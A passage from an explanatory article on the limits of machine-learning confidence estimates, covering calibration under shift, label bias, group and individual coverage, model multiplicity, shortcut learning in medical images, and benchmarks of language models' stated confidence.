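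For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, here photographs of textures, to the held-out cases used for recalibration. But Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar cases. Methods designed for shifts were not necessarily better than simpler ones.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration helped under mild distortions but could leave a model worse calibrated than no correction under severe ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the loss of calibration. A third method, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud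 but tripled it on clear images.

The two studies reach different conclusions about ensembles, probably because they built them differently. Lehmann and colleagues kept the main network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so all members of an ensemble used the same representation of each image and their predictions could differ less. The group's measurements also suggest why confidence stayed high. In the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the internal representation changed comparatively little as cloud covered the image, even though it lost just as much of the information needed for the task. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a system that declined to answer when confidence was low still answered nearly every time.

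A shift can also come from the model's settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) describes prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage met the target when the language models ran with the same numerical precision and randomness in their answers as during calibration. With other settings, average coverage on four datasets was between 83% and 90%, and under the worst mismatch it fell below the target for almost every model. New subject matter causes similar problems for language model calibration methods. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one variant of the proposed method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when it was transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another.

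Without new labels, a hospital can detect that something has changed but not how the change affects accuracy. In the screening clinic, the share of X-rays with a patch is 15% instead of 35%, which routine monitoring would pick up. But the share would also fall to 15% in a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia if a new scanner showed the patch in only 25% of them and 5% of the others. An answer of "pneumonia" would then still be right 83% of the time, compared with 40% in the screening clinic. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital needs to find out the true diagnosis for a sample of recent patients, and a hundred X-rays with a patch would be plenty.

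### Labels that record something else

New labels do not help if they have the same fault as the old ones. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the recorded labels, even if those labels measure the wrong thing. Suppose 100 patients with similar records live far from any clinic. Of these, 80 need extra care, but only 10 have had high medical costs, because the rest of those who need care rarely see a doctor. A model trained to predict costs will correctly give each patient a 0.90 probability of low cost. Anyone who reads this as "low need" will be wrong about 80 of the 100.

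This model would pass every test in the previous section, since the held-out cases contain costs too. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.90 more precise, and the members of an ensemble would all give the same estimate.

Obermeyer and colleagues documented such a case in 2019. A widely used American algorithm selected patients for programmes of extra care by predicting their health costs, as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients often had less access to care, and therefore lower costs than equally ill white patients. According to *Digital health promotion*, the algorithm gave sicker Black patients the same risk level as white patients. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that a better target would have raised the share of Black patients receiving additional support from 17.7% to 46.5%. The evidence comes from one algorithm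 at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues warned it might not apply to other implementations. The researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

No uncertainty estimate for the recorded label could have exposed this problem, because the model may well have predicted costs correctly. An auditor has to compare the predictions with another measure of what matters, for example by checking how ill patients with equal risk scores are. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this fault "label bias" and has auditors ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs before testing anything else.

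### Averages that hide a group

A model can also be well calibrated on the right label and on current cases, and still mislead about a particular group. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.90 to every one of 1,000 cases:

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 837 | 93% | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Smaller group | 100 | 63 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |

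The overall calibration error is zero, yet in the smaller group more than a third of the answers are wrong instead of a tenth. Calibration within groups is the stricter condition that

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p, G = g) = p for every confidence p and every group g,

where G is the group to which a case belongs. A model could meet it here by giving 0.93 to the larger group and 0.63 to the smaller one.

Auditors find the problem by calculating accuracy separately for each group, which requires labels and a record of each person's group. With 100 cases the result is clear enough, since 63 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 53% to 72%. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) points out that attributes such as age, gender and race are often sensitive personal data, so collecting them for an audit creates a privacy risk.

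Calibration within a few large groups may hide differences inside them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that puts little effort into learning about a disadvantaged community and gives all its members the same low probability of repaying a loan. For instance, 40 of 100 applicants might each have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 60 a 20% chance. The average is 48%, so a model that gives everyone 0.48 is calibrated within the community. If the lender requires at least 0.50, it turns down all 100, including the 40 who each have a 90% chance of repaying.

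One remedy is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in every group from a large collection. The groups can overlap and might include, for example, every group defined by a combination of four attributes. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a confidence level at which the predictions are too high or too low on average, and corrects them there. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall, so the process eventually ends and doesn't make the model less accurate.

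However, the collection can't include every conceivable group, because calibration in all of them would require practically perfect predictions. Very small groups are also impractical, because the number of labelled cases needed rises steeply as the smallest group or the permitted error gets smaller.

Prediction sets have the same weakness, since their coverage is also an average. A hospital can guarantee 90% coverage in each group by running the conformal procedure separately for each, with its own cut-off. Cresswell notes that this makes the sets larger on average and bases each cut-off on fewer held-out cases, so the coverage in a group can stray further from 90%.

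### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each individual

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how far the guarantee can be extended to smaller and smaller groups, and ultimately to each patient. In its example, a doctor tells patients that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units, with 95% coverage. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the statement could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and coverage would still be 95%.

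Coverage for every individual would mean that

P(Y is in the interval | X = x) ≥ 95% for almost every x,

where x stands for everything the doctor knows about the patient, such as age, family history and symptoms. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about how outcomes depend on x. If x includes features that vary continuously, no previous patient had exactly the same values. The method must then allow for the possibility that outcomes change abruptly at precisely this patient's values. The only way to be safe in every such situation is to give intervals so wide that their expected length is infinite.

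Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. Suppose coverage must be at least 95% in every possible group that contains at least a tenth of all patients. A crude solution is to use much wider intervals, with 99.5% coverage overall. These miss for 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fall in one group of 10%, that group still has 95% coverage. The paper's main theorem is that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than such crude constructions.

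The doctor can get a useful guarantee by fixing a limited collection of groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. Each patient then gets the widest interval that any of their groups requires. More data allows a richer collection of groups. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the largest number of patients that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If this number is small compared with the number of held-out patients, the intervals can be nearly as narrow as the groups allow. If it is more than about twice the total number of patients in the data, the doctor is back to the crude solution.

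The impossibility also applies only when we make no assumptions about the data. If similar patients have similar outcomes, some methods have coverage that approaches the target for each individual as the data grow. But this guarantee depends on the assumption being true, and it is only approximate with a finite amount of data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still lists the original result among the fundamental limits of the field.

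### Which cases does "90%" describe?

A confidence of 90% therefore describes a class of cases, and the figure depends on which cases the class includes. Suppose the smaller group in the 1,000 cases above consists of patients under 30. A model that ignores age gives its diagnosis of a 25-year-old a confidence of 0.90. A model that takes age into account might make the same diagnosis with a confidence of 0.63. Both models are calibrated over the 1,000 cases, even though their confidence in this diagnosis is very different.

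Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. The second figure seems more relevant because its class is closer to the patient, but the patient also belongs to many other classes. For example, the 25-year-old's images may come from a new scanner, and the model may be right on 95% of the patients whose images come from it. We could look only at patients under 30 with images from the new scanner, but if the test data includes just five of them and the model was right on four, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Narrower classes resemble the patient more but provide less evidence, and in a class containing only this patient, the model's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

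Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume a true probability for each individual, but they define it relative to all the information available to the algorithm, so one more blood test can change it. They also explain why some classes should not count. In their example, a forecaster predicts the weather a year ahead, giving each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city could complain that the forecast was far too pessimistic for her two sunny days, but nothing distinguished those days beforehand. The 100 wrong answers among the 1,000 cases are the same kind of class. A confidence of 0.90 was much too high for every one of them, but we can identify them only in hindsight.

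## What does confidence reveal about how a decision was reached?

A confidence value depends only on a model's predictive distribution. Models that work in different ways can produce the same distribution for the same input. Even a well-calibrated confidence value therefore cannot show which process produced a decision.

### Two loan models with the same output

A lender with records of 1,000 past borrowers could easily end up with two such models. In this invented example, every borrower with a low ratio of debt to income lived in the north of the city, and every borrower with a high one lived in the south:

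| Past borrowers | Number | Repaid | Model A (debt ratio) | Model B (postcode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, northern postcode | 500 | 455 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| High debt, southern postcode | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Model A uses only the debt ratio, and model B uses only the postcode. Both give an applicant with low debt and a northern postcode a 0.91 probability of repaying, so both predictions have an entropy of 0.44 bits (the maximum for two outcomes is 1). Both models also have a calibration error of zero and identical Brier scores and AUROCs, because all these measures use only the outputs and the recorded outcomes.

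If the applicant moves to the south and nothing else changes, model A still gives 0.91. Model B gives 0.30, and the lender rejects the application. An explanation of model A's decision would have to mention debt, and one of model B's the postcode, but 0.91 is compatible with both explanations.

A cleverer formula would not help. If f(x) is the predictive distribution for applicant x, every estimate that depends on this distribution alone has the form g(f(x)). When f_A(x) = f_B(x), it follows that

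g(f_A(x)) = g(f_B(x)) for every formula g.

This applies to confidence, entropy and any other summary of the distribution for one case. It does not apply to methods that examine the inside of a network or compare its outputs for different inputs. The drop from 0.91 to 0.30 shows that model B uses the postcode, but the lender has to change the input to find this out, which amounts to constructing a counterfactual explanation.

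*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses the term procedural multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models reach their predictions by different processes. It cites an example by Anders and colleagues in which two credit-scoring models make identical predictions, yet the explanation for one refers to gender and the other to income and tax payments. Any two models with different decision processes will make different predictions on some possible input, but developers cannot observe the difference if their data contain no such input.

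### When the two features part

Epistemic uncertainty might seem to escape this argument, because it comes from several models instead of one. Suppose the lender combines models A and B in an ensemble, and the next applicant has low debt and a southern postcode, a combination that is missing from the records:

| | Probability of repaying | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.88 |
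| Average prediction | 0.605 | 0.97 |

The average entropy of the two members is 0.66 bits, so the remaining 0.31 bits come from disagreement between them. Disagreement was zero for all 1,000 past borrowers. The lender can now see that the outcome for this applicant depends on the choice of model, which it could not have learned from either model's confidence. That is a good reason to review the application by hand.

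The lender still doesn't know which feature is responsible. Two other models, one using age and the other employment history, could give the same probabilities of 0.91 and 0.30, and therefore the same entropies.

The ensemble also depends on its members being different. If every member had learned to use the postcode, they would all give this applicant 0.30. The disagreement would be zero, and all 0.88 bits of entropy would count as aleatoric. If debt actually determines repayment, the applicant has a 91% chance of repaying, and nothing in the ensemble's output would indicate this.

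### Confident outputs that rest on shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that appeared to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated which parts of the images they used. The training data combined two collections, one of 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and one of 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly.

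The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did worse on the other collections, even though their X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Simpler networks did not transfer any better.

Saliency maps, which show the pixels that contribute most to a prediction, often highlighted the small markers that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. The style of these markers differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the X-ray without COVID-19, the log odds of the disease rose by 13.85, enough to turn a probability of 0.001 into 0.999. In the X-ray with COVID-19, they fell by 5.63, enough to turn 0.99 into 0.26. As a control, the team swapped 1,000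 random patches of the same size. None lowered the output for the COVID-19 image as much as the marker did, and only four raised the output for the image without COVID-19 more than the marker did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log odds by 6.57.

These edits were made to individual images, so they show how strongly the networks could respond to a marker, not how many diagnoses depended on one. DeGrave and colleagues also did not measure calibration. But the experiment is a real counterpart to moving the loan applicant, because changing something medically irrelevant changed the output. Nobody could have learned the markers' role from the original probabilities. One of the six publications the team cites for this risky way of assembling training data was about estimating uncertainty in COVID-19 detection.

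Even testing a model at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in images from other hospitals as well. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both the original hospital and the new one, a model that relies on it can remain accurate and well calibrated at the new one.

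Other studies have found similar faults in medical images. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examined models that diagnose a collapsed lung. Some patients in the two datasets already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the models performed worse when the researchers excluded these patients' images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether particular image properties alone could separate COVID-19 X-rays from others. Sharpness and contrast were enough in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful data collection can therefore help avoid shortcuts, though this result covers only the ones the researchers tested for.

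### Can uncertainty estimates flag a shortcut?

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested this on handwritten digits. They sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ensembles of three networks to recognise the class. In some versions of the data, each class had its own colour, so the networks could learn the colour instead of the shape. They then tested the ensembles on images of the digit 0, which belonged to none of the classes.

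In this experiment, high disagreement accompanied a shortcut. With a strong colour shortcut, each network was almost fully confident, but the networks predicted different classes for most of the images, so their disagreement was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, the ensembles gave a mix of confident and uncertain predictions, and their members disagreed completely on only a few images.

In a second version of the experiment, Wimmer and colleagues replaced the coloured images with a single coloured pixel. The networks disagreed less, and when the pixel predicted the class in every training image, they began to agree again as training continued. The team also notes that ambiguous data can cause disagreement without any shortcut. High disagreement gives an auditor reason to look for a shortcut, but low disagreement doesn't rule one out. The evidence comes from small ensembles and very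 simple images.

A shortcut can also distort the uncertainty estimate. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes and treats points near it as uncertain. The true label depends only on whether one feature, *a*, is positive. A second feature, *b*, usually rises and falls with *a* in the training data, so the classifier learns a tilted boundary that uses both.

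Suppose the learned boundary is a + b = 0. A case with a = 1 and b = −4 belongs to the positive class, but the classifier puts it in the negative class, at a distance of 2.1 from the boundary. A case with a = 0.1 and b = 0.1 gets the correct label at a distance of only 0.14. The classifier is therefore more confident in its error than in its correct answer. In active learning, developers pay to label the cases where a model is most uncertain, so they would label the second case, from which the model would learn little, and skip the first, which would expose the shortcut.

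Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues partly addressed this problem by averaging the uncertainty over all cases from one source, such as a country or a camera. A source where the two features no longer go together should have higher average uncertainty, even if many of its individual cases do not. Choosing cases from sources with high average uncertainty produced models that were more accurate on the group where they performed worst than models trained with standard active learning. This average can show developers which source to examine, but they still have to find the shortcut.

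Accuracy is no better than confidence at revealing shortcuts, since a shortcut can make a model accurate. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) therefore looks for shortcuts in a model's internal features. It collects images of different classes that the model assigns to the same class and identifies what their internal representations have in common. This search requires access to the network and suitable images, so it can't be done from confidence values alone.

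### Decisions that flip on retraining

Equally accurate models can also disagree about real cases, which Black and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. With two possible labels, two models that are each right on 90% of cases may make the same errors and never disagree, or make entirely different errors and disagree on 20% of cases.

Often nobody deliberately chooses between such models. According to Black and colleagues, a different choice of input features, training cases, model type or the random numbers that start the training can produce a different model. Greater accuracy may not reduce the problem. In one of their illustrations, a simple model is right in about 75% of cases and a more complex one in 92%. But the complex model's boundary has more bends that can shift on retraining, so more people are close enough to it for their prediction to change.

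Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They trained 101 models for each task, each on a random resample of the same training data, and calculated the self-consistency of every test case, the probability that two of the models give it the same label. If B₀ of B models choose one label and B₁ the other, it is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

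For 101 models, the formula gives these values:

| Models in the minority | Self-consistency | Chance that two models differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 19 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 50% |

On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were at about 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Two models from the same training process would therefore disagree on at least about a fifth of the defendants. Predictions were much more consistent on Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, where most cases were above 0.9. Predictions for men were less consistent than those for women on this dataset.

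The COMPAS figures come from random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, and other models and datasets may give different results. Resampling also imitates collecting a new training set, which is a larger change than repeating the same training with different random numbers. But *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that even small variations changed the predictions for individual patients in medical tasks, while the models' overall performance remained statistically indistinguishable.

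*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the number of distinct, equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. For example, a thousand models that disagree about only a handful of defendants do less harm than two that disagree about a fifth of them. The study also recommends checking where the disagreements fall relative to the decision threshold, because an institution could then adopt a rule for those cases, such as resolving doubt in the defendant's favour.

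Researchers disagree about whether such flips are unfair. Black and colleagues argue that the flips undermine the justification for a rejection, because the lender could have used an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. Creel and Hellman, whom they cite, consider arbitrariness a problem only when many institutions use the same algorithm and one arbitrary rejection shuts a person out everywhere.

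### What confidence does reveal

The most direct information confidence gives about a decision is how close the model's score is to the decision boundary. For a logistic model with a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.55 means a score of 0.2, and a probability of 0.91 means a score of 2.3. Lowering the score by 0.3 reduces 0.55 to 0.48, which flips the decision, but reduces 0.91 only to 0.88. Applicants cannot tell from this distance how much they would have to change to get a different decision. In model B, a change of address alone is enough to lower the probability from 0.91 to 0.30.

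An ensemble can also show when an estimate is based on little data. Suppose 455 of 500 past borrowers in one group repaid their loans, and 10 of 11 in another. A single model might give both groups a 0.91 probability of repayment. If each member of an ensemble trains on a fresh resample of the borrowers, most estimates for the large group will be between 0.88 and 0.94, while most for the small group will be between about 0.73 and 1.

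The same spread indicates how fragile a decision is. If the lender requires a probability of at least 0.80, about 7% of the members will reject applicants from the small group, and almost none will reject applicants from the large one. Finding this out requires repeated training. Cooper and colleagues stress that calibration does not measure whether other models from the same training process would agree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) likewise points out that calibrated models can make conflicting predictions, and describes the exact relationship between uncertainty estimates and multiplicity as an open question.

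A person's label can stay the same across retraining and still be wrong. All 101 models may rely on the same shortcut, for example, or the recorded labels may measure the wrong thing.

### Do explanations show whether an output is right?

Explanations might supply the reasons for a decision that confidence omits, and might also reveal errors. Many standard explanations are feature attributions, which score each input feature by its importance to the prediction. LIME, a widely used method, makes small random changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the explanation.

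Even a perfectly faithful attribution doesn't show whether the output is right. Model A approves all 500 past borrowers with low debt because their debt is low. Of these, 455 repaid and 45 did not, so the same correct explanation accompanies 455 right predictions and 45 wrong ones. The explanation also doesn't include the 91% repayment rate, which the lender can learn only from the outcomes.

Explanations may make a doubtful output look more reliable. Cresswell notes that LIME explains the predicted label without taking the model's uncertainty into account. It can therefore give as definite an explanation for a prediction with a probability of 0.51 as for one with a probability of 0.99. The explanation is also uncertain, because the order of the most important features can depend on which random changes LIME makes to the input and how many it makes.

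Attributions may also be unfaithful, and some can be designed to deceive. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. One participant doubted whether explanations constructed after training reflect what happens inside a model, and the report cites research in which such explanations concealed unfairness. A participant from healthcare argued that clinicians also need to know how confident a model is in a suggested diagnosis, especially for rare diseases.

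Developers have to compare a model's outputs with the correct answers to find out where it makes mistakes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did this for a model that predicted people's incomes with 80% accuracy. They argue that a confidence score does not show why a prediction might be wrong, so they trained a separate decision tree to predict the model's errors from people's characteristics. They balanced the training data so that guessing would be 50% accurate, and the tree was only 66% accurate. It can describe groups in which errors are common, but it often fails to identify individual errors.

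The methods therefore leave different things out:

| What a user may want to know | Calibrated confidence | Ensemble disagreement | Faithful feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often are outputs like this right? | Yes, for cases like those in the test | No | No |
| Which features led to the output? | No | No | Yes |
| Might an equally accurate model decide differently? | No | Yes, if the ensemble includes such a model | No |
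| Is the feature a proper ground for the decision? | No | No | Only with outside knowledge |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. Saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues because radiologists know that a marker is not a sign of disease. A faithful attribution would show that model B relies on the postcode. But in the lender's records the postcode predicts repayment exactly as well as debt does, so no calculation on those records can determine which feature matters. The lender would need to know something about why people default, or to observe borrowers with low debt in the south.

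## How far can a language model's confidence be trusted?

Most people who use a language model can get a confidence value from it only by asking it to state one. In recent tests, these stated values were informative for some models and nearly useless for others, and a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how informative they were.

### How well do current models do?

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions, which are kept private so that developers can't train on them. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter are calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. Some ask for exact words from well-known books, and the rest are meant to be unanswerable by anyone who wasn't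 there, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was correct. A refusal counted as a random guess with a confidence of 25, so models gained nothing by declining hard questions.

The team used the Brier score, for which lower values are better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and always gives a confidence of 25% can expect a score of

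0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The comparison with guessing is harder to interpret than it looks. A model that is right on 60% of the questions and always gives a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is worse than the guesser's. It is more informative to compare each model with a version of itself that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The last column of this table contains that score, calculated from the published accuracies:

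| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

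The two leading models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave more correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence values better separated right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence values separated them best. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five models that scored worse than the guesser, but its confidence values still carried some information. Those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were about as useful as giving the same confidence for every answer, and Flash-Lite would have scored far better by doing that. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence values were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

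Within a model family, the larger model of each generation had the better score. With more computation spent on reasoning, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Newer models did not always score better, since Flash-Lite did worse than older Google models.

Multiple-choice questions also make it easy to state a probability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on logical and mathematical proofs. In a task that required filling gaps in chains of equations, many of the models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence, and the paper concluded that a simple confidence threshold would be unreliable.

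### Searching through documents

Much professional work involves finding an answer in a pile of documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tests this with 41 questions about an artificial folder of financial documents. To determine whether a fund may buy more of an investment, for example, a model has to find the rules in force on the day of the meeting, the clause that limits the size of a holding, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. Six models answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder.

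The results for two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, differ considerably:

| Model | Documents | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole folder | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2 | 65.0% |
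| Fable 5 | Whole folder | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| Fable 5 | Whole folder | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4 | 65.4% |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers. A user could not have set a threshold that caught its errors without also rejecting many correct answers. Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of the scale. Just below the top, it was overconfident by about 20 percentage points, though that range contained only 46 answers. Its confidence values were still useful for deciding which answers to check, because a much higher share of the answers below 90 were wrong.

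Part of the overconfidence may come from the grading. The automatic grader searched each answer for the text of the reference answer or a listed variant, so it could mark "$8.4M" wrong if the reference was "$8.4 million". When Sánchez accepted more equivalents like this, 46 answers changed from wrong to right. If these were spread evenly, they would add about four right answers to each set of 123, or 3 percentage points, not enough to explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. Another question required a detail it had not asked for, and only the three models that happened to mention it got credit.

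Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the whole-folder test came with a confidence of at least 80. Under a provisional regrading, which also reduced the number of wrong answers, the share fell to about 50%. Sánchez, the paper's only author, works for Toryx. He reviewed a sample of the answers himself, but without seeing which model had produced them. He concludes that confident errors remain common under every grading he tried, but he gives no exact rate and does not rank the models.

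### When "I don't know" is an option

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. For each of 200 cases, participants give a diagnosis and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

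Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists in its share of correct diagnoses, but it did not score the most points. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

The points measure something different from calibration. If full marks for a case are 10 points, a confident diagnosis that is correct with probability p earns on average

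10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5. If gains and losses also match at the lower confidence levels, the best strategy is to give the highest confidence to every diagnosis that is more likely right than wrong and decline the rest. Unlike the Brier score, the rule then gives a participant no reason to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance. It mainly tests whether a model declines when it should. A hospital would want a threshold higher than 50% if a wrong diagnosis there does more harm than a right one does good. The lab has announced a full scientific paper, which may give more detail on the scoring.

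### Semantic entropy on five answers

Besides stated confidence, the common signals are token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, can combine both of these signals.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia five times and gets these answers, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability of this exact wording | Meaning |
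|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra." | 0.15 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.05 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 0.08 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney." | 0.02 | Sydney |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample the answers with some randomness switched on, since otherwise the model would give the same one each time.
2. Group the answers that entail each other, which here gives a group of three and a group of two.
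3. Give each group a probability. The simplest way is to count answers, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. If token probabilities are available, add up the probabilities in each group, here 0.40 and 0.10, and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives 0.8 and 0.2.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups. It is 0.67 with the counts and 0.50 with the token probabilities.

Without the grouping, the five wordings would count as five different answers, and the entropy would be log 5, or 1.61, even though the answers named only two cities. The grouping can also go wrong. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the measure is only as good as the test for shared meaning.

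Five answers are also a small sample. If a model answers "Canberra" 80% of the time, all five answers will agree in about one attempt out of three, and the entropy will be zero. The entropy will also be zero if the model always answers "Sydney".

Agreement among a model's sampled answers is often a good signal that they are correct. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and programming. Two methods that measure how similar the sampled answers are did best overall, although results depended on the task. Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty by every method they could apply. That could be because larger models are right more often, but a model can also become more consistent in its errors.

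Putting a question to several different models may not avoid repeated errors. In the data-room test, the six models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, where independent errors would give about zero, though it fell to 0.21 under the provisional regrading. Agreement among models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

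### Why reliably repeated errors look certain

Developers can train a model to give better confidence values. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open models and investigated what the models learned. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model had to predict how likely it was to answer correctly. The questions came from science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

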